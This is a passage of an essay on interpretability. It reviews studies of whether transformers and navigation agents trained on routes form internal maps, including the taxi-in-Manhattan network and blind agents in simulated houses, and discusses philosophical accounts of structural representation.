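Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a map. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are so rarely full. Telling two positions apart can require long sequences of moves, so they devised two tests that use such sequences:

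- **Compression:** Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one route. The pair fails if any move in any of them has a probability below 1% after the other route.
- **Distinction:** Two routes to different places should allow different continuations, and the network has to get those differences right.

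They also simulated detours by replacing some of the network's moves with random legal ones.

| Network trained on | Current intersection, linear probe | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
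| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Compression is a strict test. If the continuations are 60 moves long, a network has to pass 1,800 checks for each pair, and one that fails one check in a thousand will fail on about five pairs in six.

The researchers then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They sampled routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced each one on a plan with the intersections in their true places. They drew the real street when a move was legal. If a route went east where no street leads east, they added one, choosing the nearby endpoint that let the rest of the route continue the longest. The resulting map has streets labelled northwest that head east, and others that would have to pass above other streets.

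As a control, the researchers took a set of correct routes and relabelled one move at random in some of them. The number of routes they altered matched the number the network had got wrong. The map drawn from this set looked much more like Manhattan than the map drawn from the network's routes. The researchers concluded that the network's errors were more than occasional slips in following a correct map.

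### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of this same random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a vector, the intersection's *feature*. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this was right at least 90% of the time.

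Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these features. Suppose a taxi is at intersection X, one block south of its destination, and intersection T is one block west of the destination. The right move from X is north, and from T it is east. They subtracted the feature of X from the activations, added the feature of T, and checked whether the network chose east. In 200 such scenes, the network made the predicted move 93% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with the features of random intersections. Over a much larger set of scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

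To test the streets, they inserted an intersection's feature into an otherwise averaged prompt, gave the network a legal move, and checked which of 4,516 features grew the most. The feature for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

The network keeps a running estimate of its position instead of recomputing it from the whole list of moves. Erasing position from its earlier states on rides of 27 to 34 moves reduced the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%.

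A separate plane in the activations encodes the direction of the destination as an angle, with a median error of 18 degrees. When the researchers set the angle themselves, the taxi headed that way. Following the streets does not depend on this plane, but reaching distant destinations largely does. When the researchers removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away only 23% of the time, instead of 94%.

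### How a network with a good map gets lost

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to interference between features rather than to a poor map. The network packs thousands of features into a small space (244 dimensions contain 90% of their variance), so the features can't all be perpendicular, and activating one partly activates others.

Let *w* be the strength of the true intersection's feature in the current activations. A wrong feature at an angle θ to it automatically gets a strength of *w* cos θ, plus some interference *n* from everything else in the activations. The wrong feature is therefore the stronger one if

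$$n > w\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

The first three columns of numbers below are medians that Beckmann and colleagues report, and the last follows from the formula.

| What happens | Strength *w* of true feature | cos θ of wrong feature | Legal moves shared | Interference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network slips but recovers | 360 | 0.65 | all | 126 |
| A wrong intersection causes an illegal move | 244 | 0.38 | a third | 151 |
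| An unrelated intersection takes over | 171 | 0.08 | none | 157 |

The interference needed is similar in all three cases. As the true feature weakens, the same amount of interference lets features for increasingly dissimilar intersections overtake it. The last two kinds of failure account for 54% of the illegal moves. In another 24%, the true feature is still the strongest, but several wrong ones together produce an illegal move. In 16%, a signal to give up and stop is also active.

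The true feature is especially weak when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. More than half of the illegal moves happened in this situation. It accounts for only 0.1% of states in the training data, because training rides typically start 9 moves from the destination. The random pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart.

This may also explain why the control map looked so much better. Relabelling one move leaves the rest of the route correct, but a network that loses track of its position may go on to make moves that suit a different part of the city, and the drawing procedure then has to add nonexistent streets to account for them.

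Beckmann and colleagues tested their account by repairing the activations. Just before moves caused by a wrong but related intersection, removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal move by 80%. When an unrelated intersection had taken over, strengthening the true feature cut it by 75%. They also reran the original tests while adding the true intersection's feature after every move:

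| Test | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs: routes without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detours (75%, always the least likely legal move): taxi reaches its destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The first row strongly supports their explanation. The other two show only partial improvement, even though the repair keeps supplying the network with its current position. More than a quarter of the rides with detours still fail, so the network has some problem besides tracking its position.

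Their argument about compression is better. Both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. In another experiment, they kept the routes the same and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the network can complete a long ride, and is a poor measure of whether it recognises that two routes lead to the same place.

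### Streets without distances

The features in the network's map of Manhattan cluster mainly by which moves are legal, so the map does not simply reproduce the city's layout. When Beckmann and colleagues sorted the features into 104 clusters, the clusters agreed much better with sets of legal moves (0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than with areas of the city (0.19).

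Two features of length 1 with a cosine of *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart, so perpendicular features are 1.41 apart. Intersections with the same legal moves have an average cosine of 0.234, which gives a distance of 1.24. Among these pairs, the closest fifth on the map have an average cosine of 0.290 and the farthest fifth have 0.213, which give distances of 1.19 and 1.25, a difference of only 5%. Two intersections at opposite ends of the island can therefore be closer in the activations than two on the same block, if the distant pair has the same legal moves.

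The streets are still represented, as operations on the features that turn one intersection's feature into that of the next. Beckmann and colleagues fitted one linear map for each of the eight moves, and these maps predicted the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time when starting from intersections left out of the fit. In the grid of cards that Recanatesi and colleagues studied, a step north added the same vector everywhere, which forced the squares into an affine grid. A separate linear map for each move is a looser requirement, so the features can have the right connections without the right distances.

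A linear probe gives a much more favorable result, predicting the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections from their features with an *R*² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the taxi network uses these coordinates. The compass must depend on relative location, but they don't trace how the network computes it.

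They argue that clustering by legal moves is useful because a network that confuses two intersections in the same cluster will still make a legal move and can recover its position afterwards. This clustering also seems to come first as the map develops. In a smaller network they followed through training, the features indicated which moves were legal before they reliably distinguished individual intersections.

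Earlier work treated the same tendency as a shortcoming. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network generalizes from little data. They randomly labelled each state of the world 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a few labelled inputs, and recorded its predictions for the other inputs. They repeated this many times with new labels. If the network generalizes in a way that matches the world, it should give the same prediction for inputs that lead to the same state, and often different predictions for inputs that lead to different states.

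In a corridor of five squares, for example, the three middle squares all allow a step left or right, so a network that generalises by legal moves would treat them as one. Vafa and colleagues found this kind of bias towards the set of legal next moves on lattice problems and the board game Othello. They also applied a version of the test for continuous quantities to a transformer they had trained on simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted the orbits accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to predict forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data they used.

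These results conflict less with the taxi reanalysis than they seem to. When a network learns from a few labelled examples, it tends to extend each label to inputs with similar activations. A network with features like the taxi network's could therefore fail this test even though it distinguishes nearly every intersection. The 2025 paper tested other networks, so this is only a prediction.

### What remains of the 2024 conclusion

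The two groups mean different things by recovering a map. Vafa and colleagues define it by the network's output, which must accept exactly the sequences of moves that are possible on the real streets. The random-walk network still fails that test, which matters to anyone who wants directions from it. But the impossible map does not show what is inside the network. Their general warning about legal next moves also still holds, and clustering by legal moves illustrates why it matters.

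For the two networks trained on shortest paths, the 2024 conclusion largely holds. Beckmann and colleagues' method located the taxi reliably at only 12.7% of intersections for shortest paths and 17.1% for noisy ones, and almost no rides with detours succeeded. Both networks still had a working compass for which way to go, but they represented the streets poorly. The random-walk network without its compass had the opposite problem.

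The low figures depend partly on the method. For the shortest-path network, a trained linear probe located the taxi correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the nearest average. But editing position along the probe's directions produced the predicted move only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits based on the averages. The network may make little use of the map, unless both kinds of edit missed the directions it uses.

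Beckmann and colleagues think the training data matter most. Random walks cover streets and turns that shortest paths avoid. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference, since the noisy shortest-path network processed more tokens in total than the random-walk network (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion).

The reanalysis doesn't cover the 2024 paper's other two subjects, Othello and a set of seating puzzles for large language models. In Othello, a network trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning it often judged the same continuation differently after two equivalent sets of clues.

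### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

The taxi network had to learn a single city, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar building has to form its map as it moves and keep it in memory. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents can't see or feel walls. They receive only the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start, so they have to learn where the obstacles are. They get a reward for moving closer to the goal and for reaching it.

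In houses they had never been in, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time. Their path efficiency, which compares each path with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46%, even with advice on whether to turn left or right. Agents without memory almost always failed, and performance improved with longer memory up to about a thousand steps.

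To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it at the end of a trip into a second blind agent, which they had trained to start with such a memory. The second agent made the same trip with 85.0% efficiency. It cut out the first agent's detours and took shortcuts through places the first agent had not visited. The memory was equally useful for the return trip, which suggests that it held more than a list of moves to repeat.

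The researchers emphasise the increase from 62.9% to 85.0%, but this overstates the effect of the memory. A second agent that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, was only about 13 points less efficient than one with the real memory. Part of the rest of the increase arises because the researchers left out the trips on which the first agent had failed. Even so, 13 points is a substantial benefit, and it depends on learning, since the untrained network's memory did not provide it.

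A decoder could also use the memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The drawn plan's overlap with the true plan was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for one drawn from an untrained network's memory. Some of the detail must come from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. When an agent had walked along one wall, for instance, the decoder drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

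The agents' memory was selective, in that their past positions were harder to decode if they belonged to a detour that had led back to where it started. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a decodable floor plan in agents with a depth camera, although these agents received strictly more information than those without one. The researchers conjecture that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the walls may not need to remember them.

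## When a matching shape counts as representing space

So far, "representation" has meant only a vector of activations. The claim that a network represents space is stronger, and researchers usually base it on two premises: relations between the network's activations mirror relations between places, and the network's processing depends on those relations between activations. Beckmann and colleagues argue this way about the taxi network. The network's features match the intersections and streets of Manhattan, and its moves change as predicted when they edit the features. They conclude that the network meets two conditions philosophers have set for representing the world.

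Philosophers call this *structural representation*, and their usual example is a paper map. Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the match as a pairing of internal states with things in the world, in which a pattern of relations among the states preserves a pattern of relations among the things. The two patterns can involve different kinds of relations. For example, strong excitation between two place cells can correspond to closeness between two places.

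### Newman's objection

Matches of this kind are very easy to find. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all. Some relation will give a collection of things any structure, provided the collection has the right number of members. Knowing only that such a relation exists therefore tells us nothing more than how many things there are.

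Suppose an untrained network has a single activation, and gives four rooms along a corridor the values 5, 2, 9 and 4. Judged by the differences between these values, rooms 1 and 4 are the closest pair, though they are at opposite ends. Now define a function *g* with *g*(5) = 1, *g*(2) = 2, *g*(9) = 3 and *g*(4) = 4, and measure distance by

$$D_g(u, v) = |g(u) - g(v)|$$

By this measure, the activations match the corridor perfectly, but with a different *g* they would match the rooms in any other order just as well. Any decodable code, meaning one that gives different places different vectors, is likewise an isometry under some relation, because *g* can be the decoder that turns each vector back into its place.

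Newman anticipated the objection that *g* is just a list and that only real relations should count. He takes four objects named *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation that links *a* to each of the others and links no other pair. This relation looks like an arbitrary list, but it is also the relation of having names from different alphabets. Similarly, *g* has a formula, because a cubic polynomial passes through its four values. Counting only "important" relations doesn't solve Russell's problem either. On his view, we know nothing about the relations among unperceived events except which events they link, so we have no basis for calling one relation more important than another.

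Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as one event being causally next to another. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* similarly gives up the idea that our knowledge is purely structural. It relies on what Rudolf Carnap called founded relations, which are physical relations we can experience. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis defends Russell and argues that Newman fails to show that claims about structure are uninformative.

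Interpretability researchers are in a better position than Russell because they can inspect both the activations and the space they are compared with. Newman allowed that a claim about structure is important if it concerns a definite relation. "The straight-line distances between these activations match the distances between the rooms" is such a claim, and it is false of the untrained network. Newman's objection therefore applies to the extent that researchers searched for a relation that fits. Someone who tries many layers, decoders and distance measures and reports the best match has partly constructed a *g*.

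### Does the network use distance?

A relation that a researcher names in advance may still make no difference to the network. Williams takes an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and those differences might happen to mirror something in a person's surroundings, but presumably no process in the brain responds to colour. Shea therefore counts only relations that the system's own processing is systematically sensitive to.

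It isn't obvious that distance between activation vectors qualifies. A layer of a network multiplies the activations by a matrix of learned weights *W*, so if two vectors differ by *u*, the next layer receives a difference of *Wu*, whose squared length is

$$\lVert Wu \rVert^2 = u^{\top}(W^{\top}W)\,u$$

This is proportional to the ordinary squared distance for every *u* only if *W*ᵀ*W* is a multiple of the identity matrix. In the stretched plane, the encoded distances put the two chargers in the wrong order. But if the next layer divides the first activation by 3, the order is right again, and the agent walks to the nearer charger. A researcher who measured straight-line distances between the vectors would conclude that the network encoded the distances incorrectly, even though the agent would behave correctly. Another part of the network might use only *y* from the same vectors, so there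 may be no single distance that the whole network uses.

If we instead define the relevant distance as whichever one the learned weights compute, we come close to allowing *g* again. For example, given the right five weights, a later layer can output any layout from the one-hot code for a corridor. Shea excludes such cases by requiring that the relation exist independently of how later processing reacts to each vector. A practical version of this requirement is to check whether the same weights work for places that weren't used to set them. A one-hot code needs a new weight for every new place, whereas a two-number affine code of a plane needs only two weights and a constant to compute a coordinate everywhere. Park's invented Atlantic cities were roughly this kind of test, and the network often failed it.

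Some evidence suggests that language models use relations between vectors. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. When the model answered "Warsaw" for Poland, certain layers added a vector to the activations. When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it produced "Beijing". Often the edit only raised the right city's rank among the possible answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. The experiment suggests that the model uses the offset between a country and its capital. Williams leaves open whether models are sensitive to distance more generally.

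The taxi network tends to confuse intersections whose features are close, so closeness between features clearly affects its behavior. But intersections with close features mostly have the same legal moves, wherever they are in Manhattan. If closeness represents anything in this network, it is more likely shared legal moves than nearness on the map.

### What exploitation adds to intervention

In addition to sensitivity, Shea's condition requires that the system *exploit* the match, meaning that the match helps explain why the system succeeds at its task. Williams imagines that distances between activations in a frog's brain happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if processing in the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between activations, the asteroids would not explain anything the frog does well.

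Place cells are the standard example of a matching shape that does represent space. In several models of route planning, before moving, a rat activates its place cells in sequence along possible routes and uses the links between cells to find the shortest one. If real rats do this, they find short routes because the links between cells match which places are close together, and a rat with the wrong links would take longer routes.

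Shea says that a system's history determines its tasks, which are the outcomes that natural selection, survival or learning from feedback favoured when its behaviour became established. For a network, that history is its training.

Many intervention experiments don't test this condition. Beckmann and colleagues offer their "teleportation" edit as evidence of exploitation. They swapped one intersection's feature for another's, and the network made the right move for the new intersection. But a network could pass this test with a table that lists the right move for each intersection and destination, without using any relation between features. Shea makes the same distinction about honeybees. Each dance directs other bees towards nectar, and similar dances indicate similar directions. But the bees don't compare dances, so they don't exploit the relations between them.

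Beckmann and colleagues' street test is better evidence, because the network used a relation between features to get from one intersection to the next. To show that the match with real streets explains the network's success, researchers could change a few of these links between features, so that going north from one intersection leads to the wrong feature, and check whether rides fail after using those streets and not others.

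Interventions can also succeed too easily. In an *interchange intervention*, researchers hypothesise that a network follows a certain algorithm and that part of its activations stores one of the algorithm's variables. They replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm this way if they can use an arbitrarily complicated function to locate the variables. In one experiment, the interventions got a perfect score on language models with random weights, for a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name.

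This is much like Newman's objection, with causal relations in place of static ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also warn that loose rules for such mappings may allow too many claims about representation. The taxi edits are far more constrained. Beckmann and colleagues tuned little besides the layer and the strengths of the edit. They tried 25 combinations of strengths, and even the worst produced the predicted move in 49% of scenes.

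Some philosophers doubt that exploiting a structural match makes something a representation. Morgan argues that structural representations also occur in systems without minds, such as plants, so they aren't distinctively mental. This matters little for interpretability, since a network could have a map without a mind. Artiga (2026) criticises the view that mechanisms that exploit such a match are central cases of representation and differ significantly from detectors. Facchin points out that philosophers disagree about whether structural representations differ from indicators, and traces such disagreements to how they apply the term. The distinction is hard to draw in networks too. An activation that rises steadily with latitude detects latitude, but its values also form a one-dimensional map.

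Because Shea's account appeals to history, it implies that two networks with identical weights could represent different things if training had rewarded them for different tasks. We could not then tell what a network represents from its weights alone, which is odd but not necessarily a flaw in the account.

 Content is supposed to explain success, and the weights alone don't determine what counts as success.

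### Which space?

A map that a network uses may still match several things at once. It could be a map of physical space, of the graph of possible moves, or of how people describe places. These usually agree fairly well, but they differ in cases like the following.

| Case | If the map is of physical space | If it is of possible moves | If it is of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms share a wall with no door | Close | Far | Depends on how often texts mention them together |
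| Someone opens a door in that wall | No change | Closer | No change until people write about it |
| Writers often mention two distant cities together, such as London and New York | Far | Far | Close |

A probe can fail to reveal such differences. The taxi network's random walks depend on which streets meet and in which direction they run, but not on how long they are. If Manhattan were twice as long from north to south and every street kept its compass label, the same walks would be possible and the network could be the same. A linear probe would recover the new latitudes as well as the old ones by doubling its weights. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the network represents Manhattan's length relative to its width.

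An agent's possible actions also limit which space it can represent. Terekhov and O'Regan suggest that real space might have extra dimensions that we experience as non-spatial properties because we can't make the movements that would compensate for them. They also imagine an agent that lives among sounds and has a map with the same structure as a line in physical space. We can't identify this as a map of pitch from its shape alone. We also need to know the task, in which the agent succeeds by matching changes in pitch.

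Language models are a hard case because they learn from descriptions of the world, which can differ from the world itself. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about what people write. Williams argues that pre-training rewards a model only for predicting likely text, whereas fine-tuning on human ratings can reward it for being correct, so the two kinds of model have different tasks. The second half of this argument has a gap, because raters reward what they believe, including common mistakes about geography. A robot rewarded for reaching a place avoids this problem, because walls block its path regardless of what anyone believes.

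The task doesn't settle the question by itself either. To imitate someone with poor geography, a model trained only to predict text might start from the correct answer and then move away from it. Williams therefore proposes that researchers adjust the geometry of a layer to match the real world more closely, then separately adjust it to match word statistics, and see which change improves performance more. They would measure performance by how probable the answers are for a pre-trained model, and by whether the answers are true for a fine-tuned one. The experiment needs cases where the two structures differ. For instance, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

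Chen and colleagues' experiment, which moved cities towards or away from their true locations, comes close to this. Williams has reservations because it scored pre-trained models on whether their outputs were true, and varied only how closely their representations matched the real world.

### How a map can be wrong

A network represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. The world-to-representation map *h* assigns a vector to every state of the world, so if each vector represented whatever state produced it, no vector could be wrong, and representation could not explain the network's mistakes.

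Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, but interference makes the feature for Y the strongest. The exploitation condition implies that this feature represents Y, because during training its effects on the next move were useful when the taxi was at Y. Its activity at X is therefore an error that explains why the network picks a move that is legal at Y but impossible at X.

This is an error about location, like that of a hiker who has the right map but thinks she is in the next valley. The map itself can also be wrong, for instance if it contains a street that doesn't exist. Whether a distortion counts as an error depends on how the network uses the map. The stretched plane is harmless if the next layer undoes the stretch, but misleading if the agent compares the encoded distances directly.

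A probe's errors aren't necessarily the network's errors. Reno is farther west than Los Angeles, but a probe on a language model's activations might place it to the east. To check whether the model makes the same error, researchers could ask it which city is farther west. If it answered incorrectly, and editing its activations to move Reno west corrected the answer, that would be good evidence that the model represented Reno in the wrong place. If it answered correctly without the edit, either the probe misread the activations or the model didn't use them for this question.

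### What an interpreter may conclude

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A flexible decoder recovers position | The activations contain position | How the vectors are arranged |
| A linear probe works on held-out places, and much better than on an untrained copy | Training made position easy to read | Distances, and whether the network reads position at all |
| Distances match under a measure chosen in advance | The vectors share the geometry of the places | Whether the network is sensitive to that measure |
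| Editing one place's vector produces the predicted answer | The network uses the vector to stand for that place | Whether it uses relations between vectors |
| Editing the relations produces the predicted errors | The network uses the layout | Which of several matching structures the layout represents |
| A closer match with physical space improves performance more than a closer match with its rivals | The network represents physical space | How precisely |

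All of this evidence depends on knowing the true layout. Researchers need it to train probes, compare distances, predict what an edit should do, and distinguish physical space from other interpretations. They have no such standard for most other things a network might represent.

Colour is an intermediate case. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues that found a modest but statistically significant match between language models' activations for colour words and CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for perceived colour. Researchers can measure colour perception without relying on text, but they can't do the same for honesty or danger, where the standard is usually labels from people or another model. A probe that predicts those labels may be detecting the property, the labellers' opinions about it, or the wording that tends to accompany it. Williams's experiment can't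 separate these possibilities unless researchers have cases where the property and its descriptions differ, and know which is which.

Space also has an unusually rich structure, since thousands of places have to fit into two dimensions. A good match under a measure chosen in advance is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. Many other properties have only an order. Suppose researchers rank five situations from least to most dangerous and look for an activation that rises in the same order. A random activation has a 1 in 120 chance of doing so, so a layer with 4,096 independent random activations would contain about 34 that fit. Using more situations would prevent these chance matches, but it wouldn't show whether the researchers ranked the situations correctly.

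The controls developed for maps still work for properties such as dishonesty. Researchers can hold out examples, compare the model with an untrained network, and predict the effect of an edit before making it. But we can't infer from a probe's accuracy on latitude how accurately the same method would find dishonesty. Researchers could test the method on artificial worlds where they set the property themselves, as Park did with his invented cities, but they would still have to show that a model trained on ordinary text encodes the property in the same way.
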